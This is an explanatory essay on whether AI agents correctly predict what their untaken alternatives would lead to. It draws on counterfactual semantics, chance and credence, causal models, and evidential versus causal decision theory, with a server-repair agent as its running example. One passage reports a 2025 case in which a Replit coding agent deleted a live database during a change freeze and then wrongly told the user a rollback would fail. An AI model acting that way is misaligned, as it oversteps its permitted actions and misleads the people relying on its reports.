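# Whether AI systems accurately predict what their alternative actions would lead to

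## Why judge a system's predictions about its options apart from its choice?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and calling other software. At most steps it could do several different things, and what it does depends on what it expects each of them to lead to. Its expectations about the action it takes can soon be checked against the result, but the actions it passes over never produce results to check. The philosophy of conditional sentences, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and the statistics of forecasting all bear on how accurate such expectations are and how anyone could find out.

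An *outcome prediction* is the probability a system assigns to an outcome, supposing it takes a particular action. For example, a delivery robot might assign a probability of 0.9 to arriving by noon if it crosses the bridge. An *untaken action* is one the system could have chosen but didn't. If the robot crosses the bridge when it could have taken the ferry, taking the ferry is an untaken action. The robot can make predictions without writing them down. They may be part of the computation that picks the route, where nobody can read them directly.

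Put into words, an outcome prediction is an "if" sentence, and "if" sentences come in two kinds. An *indicative conditional* has the form "if A is the case, C is (or will be) the case". A *counterfactual conditional* has the form "if A were (or had been) the case, C would be (or would have been) the case". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams. Anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy will accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did". Someone who also thinks that Oswald acted alone will reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". (The name "counterfactual" misleads a little, since the "if" part may turn out true: a doctor can remark that Jones would show exactly these symptoms if he had swallowed arsenic, and mean it as evidence that he did.)

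Making a choice can turn one kind into the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), a speaker warns a friend, "If you go in you will get hurt". The friend stays outside, the roof collapses, and the speaker now says "if you had gone in you would have got hurt". Similarly, once an agent acts, its predictions about what will happen if it takes the other actions become predictions about what would have happened. Philosophers dispute what makes a "would have" sentence true, but for a first look it is enough to ask how often the outcome would follow if the agent took that action in that situation.

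"How often" raises a distinction between two kinds of probability, credence and chance. *Credence* is a degree of belief. A person who is 70% sure that it will rain in Canberra this week has a credence of 0.7 in rain. *Chance* is a feature of the situation and holds, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), "independently of what anyone thinks". For example, a radium atom has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. An outcome prediction is a credence, and it ought to match the chance. Chances are less clear-cut for broken software than for radium, so in practice a frequency has to stand in for the chance. If engineers could reproduce the same fault a thousand times and apply the same fix each time, they could count the successes.

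The last piece of vocabulary is *expected value*, the average of what an action's possible outcomes are worth, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Decision theorists usually write "utility" for worth, and define the expected utility of an action $A$ as

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ on the supposition that the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works this through for a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, which averages out at 4, so the walker should take it. Then the utilities change: 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet, 8 for walking dry and unburdened. The walker still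 ranks the three outcomes in the same order and the forecast is the same, but leaving the umbrella now averages 4.4 against 4, and the advice flips.

The formula can use either the agent's credences or the actual chances. Using credences gives an action's value according to the agent's beliefs, while using chances gives its real value. Most of what follows depends on the difference between these two values.

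### A failed service

Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers, and one service has gone down. The agent has time for only one of three actions: restarting the service, rolling it back to its previous version, or rebuilding it from scratch. For now, assume that reviving the service is worth 100 and failing to revive it is worth 0, whichever action the agent takes. The true chances of success are 0.8 for a restart, 0.7 for a rollback and 0.5 for a rebuild. The agent predicts 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, and restarts the service.

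The agent's restart was the best action available. A restart is worth 80 and the next best action is worth 70, so anyone who graded the agent on its action would give it full marks. But the agent expects a rollback to work one time in ten, when it works seven times in ten. The agent would have restarted for any predicted chance of rollback success below 0.8, so an observer who saw only the restart could not tell a prediction of 0.1 from one of 0.7.

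Now let a restart cost 20, whether or not it works, perhaps because it throws customers out of a neighbouring system.

| Action | True chance | Agent's prediction | True value, free restart | True value, restart costs 20 | Agent's estimate, restart costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Roll back | 0.7 | 0.1 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Rebuild | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

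The agent still estimates that restarting is best, so it restarts. *Regret* is the true expected value of the best available action minus that of the action taken. The agent's regret was zero when restarts were free and is now 10, although its beliefs about what works have not changed.

Regret depends on the expected value of an action, not on its actual outcome. A restart fails one time in five. When a free restart fails, the agent has been unlucky, and the failure alone is no reason to think the agent should have acted differently.

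### Four combinations

A prediction about an action is *accurate* when it is close to the probability, or the observed frequency, of the outcome when the system takes that action. A choice is *sound* when it picks the action with the highest expected value according to the system's own predictions and goals. A system can meet either standard without meeting the other, and the service example allows every combination, with a restart costing 20 in each case.

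| Predictions for restart, rollback, rebuild | Action | Predictions | Choice | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | Rolls back | Accurate | Sound | 70 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 | Restarts | Inaccurate | Sound | 60 | 10 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | Restarts | Accurate | Unsound | 60 | 10 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.5 | Rolls back | Inaccurate | Unsound | 70 | 0 |

The agent with accurate predictions and an unsound choice correctly predicts that a rollback is worth 70 and a restart 60, but restarts anyway, perhaps out of something like habit. The agent that gets both wrong predicts that a rollback is worth 10 and a restart 60, but chooses the rollback, which is actually the best action available.

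Two of these agents restart and lose 10; the other two roll back and lose nothing. Within each pair, the agents have the same action and regret, but their inner workings differ. *Counterfactual Reasoning of Agents*, a set of research notes, makes the same criticism of the usual tests of AI agents, which record only whether the agent completed its task. An agent that succeeds by luck can get the same score as one that succeeds because it checked its sources. The notes propose a test but report no results, though this point is logical and doesn't depend on them.

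A choice can be sound even if it rests on an unreasonable belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes its subject as "a minimal account of rationality" that leaves aside whether an agent's beliefs are reasonable and its desires appropriate, and it uses "value" to mean value according to the agent. If an agent wants to revive a service and is 99% sure that deleting it will do so, deleting it is a sound choice by this standard.

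Accuracy doesn't depend on what the agent wants or how well it reasoned. A lucky guess of 0.7 for the rollback is as accurate as a careful estimate of 0.7. An inaccurate prediction can also be reasonable. Suppose nine of the last ten rollbacks in the agent's logs failed because of a bug, and engineers fixed the bug last night without recording it. The evidence then supports a prediction of about 0.1, which is far from the actual chance of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists evidential support as a concept of probability separate from personal confidence and physical chance.

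"Revealed preference" theory, which is popular among economists, holds that to prefer an option is simply to choose it or be disposed to choose it. Someone who accepts this theory and also infers an agent's predictions from its choices can always find numbers that make a single choice look sound. For example, if the agent restarted, it must have thought restarting was best. The table would then have no place for an agent with accurate predictions and an unsound choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists hold instead that a preference is a judgement that explains a choice and is distinct from it. The table's four combinations require that view, as well as some way to learn an agent's predictions other than by watching what it does, such as asking for them or examining the calculation that produced the action.

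### Where the difference shows in practice

An agent's wrong predictions about the options it rejects can be ignored only while restarts stay free and nobody else uses the predictions. People build agents to act, so under those conditions an agent that picks the best action has done its job, whatever it predicts for the alternatives. The false figure of 0.1 does no harm, and an engineer who spent a week correcting it would have wasted the week.

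If the price of a restart is $c$, its true value is $80 - c$, and it remains the best action until $c$ reaches 10. Above 10, a rollback is best, but the agent keeps restarting, and its regret is $c - 10$. When $c$ reaches 30, the agent's estimate for a restart falls to 50, equal to its estimate for a rebuild. Above 30, it rebuilds, and its regret stays at 20 however expensive restarts become. The agent never rolls back at any price. An engineer who tested it only while restarts cost less than 10 would have found no fault in its choices.

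People also use an agent's figures, because agents often describe options for a person to choose from. Anthropic trains its Claude models to pause in ambiguous situations, since only the user can settle some questions of preference or intent. A user who then takes over may know little about the options beyond what the agent has told them. Suppose a manager forbids restarts during office hours and asks what else might work. The agent reports 0.1 for a rollback and 0.5 for a rebuild. The manager reasonably orders a rebuild, worth 50, when a rollback was worth 70. The agent's error has lost 20 in value, even though the manager made the choice.

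In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. It did work, he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced, and he recovered the data. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

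The story rests largely on Lemkin's own posts and doesn't establish why the agent made the false claim. Lemkin thought that the agent had either made the answer up or not known what recovery options existed. Only the second would be a fault in its predictions, since making up an answer is a fault in reporting. Either way, the false claim about the rollback was a separate failure from the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes that included automatically separating development databases from live ones. That limits what a bad action can destroy but doesn't correct an agent that is wrong about whether lost data can be recovered.

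The two agents in the service example also need different repairs. The agent that restarts because it misjudges rollbacks needs evidence about them, such as records of past rollbacks or a copy of the system to practise on. A stricter rule for choosing would change nothing, because the agent already picks the option it rates highest. The agent that restarts despite its own estimates already puts the rollback at 0.7, so more evidence about rollbacks would not change its choice. It needs a fix to the way it turns predictions into actions.

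When an agent predicts badly and also fails to act on its predictions, fixing only one fault can make its results worse. The agent that puts the rollback at 0.1 and rolls back anyway earns 70 on average. If it is trained to follow its own estimates, it will restart instead and earn 60. An engineer who looked only at the results would correctly conclude that the training had made them worse. If the engineer had corrected the 0.1 first, the same training would not have lowered the agent's earnings.

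## What makes a claim about an untaken action true?

The server agent put a rollback's chance of success at 0.1, which was wrong because the chance was 0.7. Suppose that after restarting the service, the agent had said, "A rollback would have worked." Nobody rolled anything back, so no actual event matches the remark. Philosophers disagree about whether such a sentence can be true and, if it can, what makes it true. The answer affects what a tester should compare a prediction with.

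### The most similar worlds

Most philosophers analyse counterfactuals with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could have been. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in one particular world: of all the worlds where A holds, the one most similar to the actual world. David Lewis objected that several worlds may tie for first place. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither seems the bigger departure from history. Lewis therefore required C to hold in all of the most similar worlds where A holds. (His official wording also covers cases where worlds get more and more similar without end, such as worlds in which a short man is ever so slightly over seven feet tall.)

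The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), illustrates the difference between Stalnaker's and Lewis's rules with a fair coin that stayed in his pocket. Under Stalnaker's original rule, either "If I had tossed it, it would have landed heads" or the corresponding sentence about tails is true, because the coin lands one way or the other in the most similar world. Under Lewis's rule, both sentences are false, because worlds with heads and worlds with tails are equally similar to the actual world. Stalnaker later decided that picking one of the tied worlds is arbitrary, and that a sentence whose truth depends on an arbitrary pick is indeterminate.

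Lewis's verdict fits badly with what people say about probability. If "the coin would have landed heads" is certainly false, its probability should be 0, but people say it is 50%. Stalnaker's original rule can treat the 50% as uncertainty about which world is most similar to the actual one. That leaves unexplained what would make a heads world more similar than a tails world, since nothing about a fair coin favors either.

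Similarity is also a poor test when an action would have had large effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that Kit Fine raised in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and never pressed it. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is much more like the actual, peaceful world than one destroyed by missiles. Judged by similarity, dangerous actions would look harmless. For example, if an AI agent didn't delete a company's records, the most similar world in which it gave the delete command would be one where the command failed.

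In 1979 Lewis replied by ranking what makes a possible world similar to the actual one. Avoiding large violations of natural law matters most, then matching the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. A short circuit that stops the missiles requires an extra small violation and adds only approximate resemblance, so the war world is closer under this ranking.

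Hájek thinks no ranking of possible worlds by similarity can correctly determine which counterfactuals are true. He regards a typical counterfactual as a prediction from a hypothetical starting point, and nobody defines the truth of ordinary predictions by similarity. If a process has several possible outcomes, each with a real chance of happening, an account based only on the most similar worlds may leave some of them out.

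### Hájek's argument that most counterfactuals are false

Hájek replaces similarity with chance, and the result is drastic. Alexander Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, separates the premises of Hájek's argument, which for the untossed coin are these:

1. If someone had tossed the coin, there would have been some chance of tails.
2. If an outcome would have had some chance of happening, it could have happened. So if someone had tossed the coin, it could have landed tails.
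3. "It would have landed heads" and "it could have landed tails" cannot both be true.
4. So "it would have landed heads" is false.

The first premise holds even if the coin has only a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails. Under quantum mechanics, even everyday objects have a minute chance of behaving bizarrely, so the argument extends to almost everything. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek concludes that he can't truly say "if I were to jump, I would come down".

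Hájek also has a more direct argument, which builds on a story of Stalnaker's. Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and a thief snatches it before they can look. They quarrel over how it landed, and one of them is right. In a second version, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they quarrel over how it would have landed. Stalnaker would say that neither is right. Hájek goes further and says both are wrong, because if some fact settled how the coin would have landed, the toss would not have been a matter of chance.

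Hájek argues that the "if" part of an ordinary counterfactual leaves too many details unspecified. He quotes Dorothy Edgington's remark that even if coin tossing is deterministic, nothing follows from supposing that somebody tossed the coin, only from supposing exactly how. The same problem applies to software, even though the same program with the same inputs normally does the same thing. "If the agent had rolled the service back" doesn't specify the millisecond, the load on the network or the order in which other programs wrote to the disk. If the rollback works for some of these details and fails for others, Hájek would say that "it would have worked" is false.

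His own truth condition is

$$\text{"if } A \text{, it would be that } C\text{" is true} \iff ch_t(C \mid A) = 1$$

where $ch_t(C \mid A)$ is the chance of $C$ given $A$ at a time $t$ shortly before the events that $A$ describes. Putting another number in place of 1 gives the condition for a sentence with a probability in it. "A rollback would have worked" is then false in the server example, while "a rollback would have had a 0.7 chance of working" is true. Everyday counterfactuals such as "if I had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" are strictly false but approximately true, much as it is approximately true that France is a hexagon.

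### Replies to the argument

Hannes Leitgeb uses almost the same truth condition but requires only a very high chance, and how high depends on the context. On this condition, the cup sentence is true. Hájek replies with the example of a coin that has a 0.999999 chance of heads. If that chance is high enough, then for each toss in a series of 100 million, it's true that the toss would land heads. Together, these claims imply that every toss would land heads. But the chance of that is about $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$, and on average there would be 100 tails. The same high-chance rule therefore makes it true that the coin would not land heads every time, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

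Leitgeb can avoid the problem by denying that "C would happen" and "D would happen" together imply "C and D would happen". That is a serious drawback when the claims describe a plan. Suppose an agent rejects a plan of 1,000 independent commands, each with a 0.999 chance of working, in a context where 0.99 counts as very high. For each command, "it would have worked" is true. But the chance that all of them would have worked is about 0.37, so a user who combined the agent's true statements would greatly overestimate the plan's chance of success.

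H. Orri Stefánsson keeps ordinary counterfactuals true by positing primitive facts about what would have happened, sometimes called *counterfacts*. For example, there may simply be a fact that the untossed coin would have landed heads. On this view the third premise fails, because the possibility of tails prevents anyone from knowing that the coin would have landed heads but doesn't make that claim false. Hájek objects that counterfacts are mysterious, since nothing else about the world explains them, and that there would have to be a huge number of them, one for every supposition and more about what those facts would have been if things had been different. Even if counterfacts exist, a tester has no way to measure them.

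David Boylan argues in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that Hájek's position is harder to accept than it seems, because its skepticism extends to knowledge of the future. Suppose a plate has slipped from someone's hand, and an onlooker knows it will smash but didn't see which hand it slipped from.

1. The onlooker then knows something weaker: either the plate didn't fall from the left hand, or it will smash.
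2. People who know "either not A or C", and think A may be true, can normally conclude "if A, then C". So the onlooker knows that if the plate fell from the left hand, it will smash.
3. But there is a minute chance that a plate dropped from the left hand survives. "If it is dropped it will smash, but there's a chance it won't" sounds as bad as the corresponding "would" sentence, so chance should make this conditional false too.
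4. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the onlooker didn't know that the plate would smash.

A sceptic could argue that "will" and "would" conditionals work differently. Boylan has two further arguments against this, both based on links between the two kinds. Someone who knows that the plate will smash if it is dropped, and then learns that nobody dropped it, normally knows that it would have smashed if dropped. The link has exceptions. A detective may know that either the butler or the gardener is out to kill the Count, and so know that if the butler doesn't try, the gardener will. But once the butler has tried, it is false that the gardener would have tried if the butler hadn't. Boylan answers that the exceptions arise when only the detective's evidence connects the two halves of the conditional, whereas dropping a plate does tend to break it. He concludes that many ordinary counterfactuals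 are true and known, and that reconciling this with chance probably requires the standard for "knowing" to shift with context.

Boylan's argument counts against Hájek's claim that his own scepticism is harmless. It is weaker against outcome predictions, because an agent that gives the plate a 0.9999 probability of smashing hasn't claimed to know that it will smash.

Kocurek's reply bears more directly on predictions. Before a toss, "the coin will land heads" isn't *settled*, meaning that its chance isn't yet 1, but it may still turn out true. Kocurek thinks "would" sentences are similar. He argues that if Hájek's argument is supposed to preserve truth, its conclusion follows but its third premise fails. If it is supposed to preserve settled truth, the premises hold, but they show only that "it would have landed heads" isn't settled true. Most counterfactuals would then be unsettled, which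 doesn't make them false.

His best evidence concerns credences. Suppose nobody ever flips a certain fair coin. How confident should one be that if someone flipped it a billion times, it would land heads at least once? Almost certain, surely. But on Hájek's account the sentence means that the chance of at least one head would be exactly 1, and anyone who understands coins knows that it would be slightly less. Their credence ought to be 0. Two fair coins show the same thing: the probability that the first would land heads and the second would too seems to be a quarter, and Hájek's account again makes it 0. (Sarah Moss has noticed that stressing the word "would" makes a low credence seem right, so Hájek may be describing one genuine reading.)

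If Kocurek is right, an agent can be 70% confident that a rollback would have worked, which is how people ordinarily talk. He concedes that such a claim differs from a prediction about a coin someone is about to toss, because an untossed coin will never land and settle the matter.

### Conditionals without truth values

On the *suppositional view*, a conditional "if p, then q" expresses a person's credence in q under the supposition that p. It need not be true or false, so looking for what makes it true is a mistake. Frank Ramsey suggested in the 1920s that two people arguing over "if p, will q?" are adding p hypothetically to what they know and asking how strongly to believe q. For counterfactuals, Ernest Adams used the credence in q given p that a person had before learning that p was false.

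Credences in counterfactuals can still be better or worse. Edgington holds that the objectively correct value for "if A had happened, C would have happened" is the chance of C given A, just before A turned out to be false. For the rollback, this is 0.7. Richard Bradley also ties credence in a conditional to credence under a supposition, but he evaluates the conditional's truth at the actual world together with the world that would have been actual if A had held. Hájek counts him among those who believe in counterfacts, so an account based on suppositions can still treat counterfactuals as true or false.

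The suppositional view easily accounts for "I'm 70% confident that a rollback would have worked". It has more difficulty with longer sentences, such as "if a rollback would have worked, the manager was wrong to order a rebuild". Linguists usually derive the meaning of a long sentence from the conditions under which its parts are true, but on this view "a rollback would have worked" has no such conditions.

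Edgington's "just before" leaves unclear how far back to go. Alison Fernandes's "branchpoint" proposal also rewinds history to a point where the action was still open and lets events run forward again. Hájek advises going back a little further than the last instant, so that imagining Nixon pressing the button doesn't mean imagining him suddenly lunging at it.

The answer can depend on how far back we suppose events were different. In an example of Frank Jackson's, a thrill-seeker sits on the edge of a roof and then climbs down. There was no net, so if he had jumped, he would have died. But he wasn't suicidal, so one can also say that if he had jumped, he would have put up a net first. Similarly, a careful agent might delete a database only after copying it. If it did neither, the claim "If it had deleted the database, the data would have been lost" is true when the agent's earlier steps are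 held fixed, but false when we suppose it would have made a copy first. Which reading should guide a choice is a question for decision theory, but a tester who asks about an untaken action has to specify how far back events may change.

### Before the event and after it

Some questions about untaken actions can be answered only with information from after the choice. In an example from Sidney Morgenbesser, someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" now seems true. Before the toss, nobody could have confidently said "if you bet heads, you will win", because the chance of heads was 0.5.

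Rewinding to the moment of the offer makes the chance 0.5 again, so the later sentence is false under Hájek's truth condition. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of such cases. A natural explanation is that people hold the result of the toss fixed because betting wouldn't have affected it. If accepting the bet had meant that a different person tossed the coin, they would have no reason to hold the result fixed and would no longer be confident in the sentence.

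"What will happen if I do X?" is a *prospective* question, and "What would have happened if I had done X?" is a *retrospective* one. They can have different answers for the same action in the same situation. Suppose a rollback works exactly when a backup server is up, which is 70% of the time whatever the agent does. Before the agent acts, the right prediction is that a rollback has a 0.7 probability of working. The agent restarts the service instead, and the logs later show that the backup server was up, so a rollback would have worked this time. If success depended on something that happens only during a rollback, such as a race between two programs that the rollback starts, the logs could not show whether it would have worked, and 0.7 would remain the best answer afterwards.

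### Causal models and potential outcomes

Causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, make the difference precise. A model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from its causes. Let $B$ be 1 if the backup server is up and 0 if it is down, let $A$ be the agent's action, and let $Y$ be 1 if the service revives. When the agent rolls back, $Y = B$.

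To answer the prospective question, one performs an *intervention*: cut whatever normally determines $A$, set $A$ to "roll back", and work out the effects. The answer is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid do(A = \text{roll back})) = P(B = 1) = 0.7$$

where $do$ marks an action set from outside. The retrospective question concerns a single case, which statisticians call a unit, and takes three steps. First use the evidence from this case to update the background variables, here by learning that $B = 1$. Then set $A$ to "roll back" as before. Then compute $Y$, which is now 1.

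Whether an untaken action would have worked can depend on parts of the model that no trial reveals. Suppose a restart works 80% of the time and a rollback 70%, and this time a restart failed. Would a rollback have worked? Let $U$ be a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 that represents the hidden state of the fault, and suppose a restart works when $U$ is below 0.8. Since the restart failed, $U$ is at least 0.8.

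| When a rollback works | Success rate of rollbacks | Probability that one would have worked this time |
|---|---|---|
| When $U$ is below 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| When a separate random draw is below 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| When $U$ is above 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

All three models agree on how often each action works, so no number of trials can distinguish them if each trial either restarts or rolls back, but never does both from the same hidden state. Yet the retrospective answer ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the model.

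Statisticians often write the same idea with *potential outcomes*. Each case has one outcome for every available action, $Y(\text{restart})$ and $Y(\text{roll back})$, but only the outcome of the action the agent chooses is observed. Averaged over many cases, $Y(\text{roll back})$ is the success rate of rollbacks. In a single case where the agent restarted, it is a definite result for an action that nobody took, much like the counterfacts that Hájek rejects. A statistician who wants only averages can treat these values as bookkeeping, but someone who wants to know what would have happened this time has to treat them as real facts about the case.

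Causal models don't explain what makes a counterfactual true. Writing $Y = B$ already assumes that a rollback would work if the backup server were up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still dispute whether such equations can be understood in non-counterfactual terms. A causal model is best seen as a way to derive some counterfactuals from others.

### Three targets for a test

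A test of accuracy compares a prediction with something, and these views supply a fact, a chance or an expert's credence.

| View | What the prediction should match |
|---|---|
| Stalnaker (1968), Stefánsson, potential outcomes | The fact of whether the action would have worked this time |
| Lewis | A fact, but "would have worked" and "would have failed" are both false when the closest worlds disagree |
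| Hájek, Leitgeb, Edgington, Fernandes | The chance of success while the action was still open |
| Kocurek | A truth that may never be settled, with the chance as a guide to credence |
| Adams, Bradley | The credence of a well-informed expert who supposes that the action is taken |
| Pearl's causal models | The chance under an intervention beforehand, or the updated probability for the single case afterwards |

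The targets can be far apart. In the earlier example of the bug that engineers fixed without recording it, a rollback might now work whenever the backup server is up, which is 70% of the time. If the server happens to be up now, a rollback would in fact work, and the chance of that was 0.7. An expert with only the agent's outdated logs would put the probability at about 0.1. Predictions of 0.1, 0.7 and 1 would each get full marks against a different target and lose marks against the other two.

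The chance is the fairest target for a prediction made before the choice. Marking the agent against the fact would penalise it for not knowing the state of a server it couldn't see, and marking it against the expert would reward a reasonable mistake. Evaluators can also estimate the chance through repeated trials. But the chance is the wrong target when the question is what would have happened this time. If an agent reads in the logs that the backup server was up and says a rollback would certainly have worked, it is right, but scoring it against a target of 0.7 would mark it down.

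## Which conditional beliefs should guide a choice?

An agent can suppose that it takes an action in two ways, which match the two kinds of conditional. *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions* (Elstein and Williams, 2014) illustrates them with Nixon's nuclear button. If we suppose that he *had* pressed it, we change history at that point and follow the effects, which lead to war. If we suppose that he *did* press it, we treat this as new information and fit it to everything else we know. Since we know that there was no war, we conclude that the safeguards in the launch system must have worked.

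A calculation of expected utility can use either kind of supposition, and the two usually give the same numbers. When the numbers differ, decision theorists disagree about which kind should guide a choice.

### Two formulas for expected value

Richard Jeffrey's formula weights the utility of each outcome $o$ by the agent's credence in $o$ conditional on the action $A$:

$$EU_E(A) = \sum_{o} Cr(o \mid A)\,U(o)$$

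Here $Cr(o \mid A)$ is the credence the agent would have in $o$ if it learned only that it does $A$. The formula expresses *evidential decision theory*, the view that an agent should judge an action by the outcomes it would expect if it learned that it takes that action.

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed using the agent's credence in a counterfactual instead:

$$EU_C(A) = \sum_{o} Cr(A \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow o)\,U(o)$$

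where $A \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow o$ is short for "if the agent did $A$, $o$ would follow". This is a formula for *causal decision theory*, the view that an agent should judge an action by what it would bring about.

The two formulas give different values when an action is evidence of something that it doesn't affect. Suppose again that a rollback works exactly when a backup server is up, which is 70% of the time. The agent can't see whether the server is up, but it responds, without noticing, to small delays that are more common when the server is down, so it rolls back 90% of the time when the server is up and 10% of the time when it is down. Out of every 100 failures, the agent rolls back in 66, and the server is up in 63 of those. When the agent learns that it is rolling back, it should therefore be about 95% confident that the rollback will work. But rolling back doesn't bring the server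 up, so the agent's credence that a rollback would work if it tried one stays at 70%.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb invented a case in which this difference is enormous, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* works through a version in which an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this and is 99% confident that she predicted correctly, whichever choice it makes.

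By Jeffrey's formula, one box is worth far more than two:

$$EU_E(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$EU_E(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

The predictor doesn't even need to be very good. One box comes out ahead as long as her accuracy is above 50.05%.

For the causal calculation, let $p$ be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Nothing the agent does now can put money in or take it out, so $p$ is the same for both actions:

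$$EU_C(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$EU_C(\text{both}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of $p$, and so whatever the predictor forecast.

Two-boxers also argue that if the agent could look inside the opaque box before choosing, it would take both boxes whether it saw a million or nothing. It already knows what it would do with better information, so it seems foolish to do anything else now. One-boxers answer that the people who take one box get rich, and two-boxers reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people.

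Both sides can agree on every fact about how the game goes, so more records of past games would not settle the dispute. They accept that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, and that nobody's choice changes what is in the box.

### When no outcome "would" follow

Gibbard and Harper recognised a gap in their own formula. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* demonstrates it with a bet on a coin that is about to be flipped. The bet costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads, so if you take it, you will lose $99 on heads and $100 on tails.

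On Lewis's rule for counterfactuals, "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false, as with the coin that stayed in Hájek's pocket. If you are certain of that, you give each a credence of zero, and the formula yields

$$0 \times (-99) + 0 \times (-100) = 0$$

Refusing the bet is also worth 0, so by this formula a certain loss of at least $99 is no worse than keeping your money. The error arises because the formula's weights add up to 0 instead of 1, as an average requires.

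Lewis's repair uses credences about chances, since it can still be true that the coin would have a 0.5 chance of landing heads. The probability of an outcome, on the supposition of an action, is then the agent's average estimate of what the chance would be:

$$P_A(o) = \sum_{x} x \cdot Cr(\text{if the agent did } A \text{, the chance of } o \text{ would be } x)$$

The bet now has the correct expected value, −$99.50. The same formula works when an agent doesn't know the chance. Suppose an agent is 75% sure that engineers have fixed a bug. It thinks a rollback has a 0.9 chance of working if they have and a 0.1 chance if they haven't. Its outcome prediction is then $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. Because the agent never has to believe that a rollback *would* work, it can choose sensibly even if Hájek is right that most ordinary counterfactuals are false.

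Sometimes even the chance of an outcome may be unsettled. The philosopher James Joyce asks what chance there is that an extra child you never have would grow up to be a dentist. He thinks the actual facts don't make any number reasonable, so he only requires the agent's probability to fall within limits. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that an action would have a 0.8 chance of success or no definite chance at all. The first possibility alone makes the probability of success at least $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and the probability of failure at least $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Any prediction of success between 0.4 and 0.9 is then allowed, and a tester would have no basis for requiring one exact figure.

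### "If I do" or "if I did"?

An agent that reasons in words has to use some kind of "if" sentence. Gibbard and Harper thought it should use counterfactuals, since choosing means asking what would happen if one performed each act. Keith DeRose argues that deliberation uses indicatives.

DeRose (2012) compares "If the house is not painted, it will soon look quite shabby" with "If the house were not to be painted, it would soon look quite shabby". DeRose classes the second sentence with the indicatives, although it looks like a counterfactual. In his view, "were" draws attention to the possibility that the "if" part will turn out false, for instance because the owner will probably paint the house. David Barnett disputed this classification. He also objected that DeRose used the concept of deliberation to explain what the sentences mean, and that this requires too much of someone who merely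 understands them. DeRose defended the classification and replied that the two sentences differ in literal content, in ways that matter when people deliberate.

The grammar of a conditional doesn't by itself settle how many boxes an agent should take. But the suppositional view holds that credence in the indicative "if A, then B" is credence in B conditional on A. On that view, an agent that deliberates with indicatives is using Jeffrey's formula, and "if I take both boxes, I'll get only $1,000" is an excellent reason to take one box. A two-boxer who deliberates with indicatives has to explain why that conditional isn't a reason to take one box.

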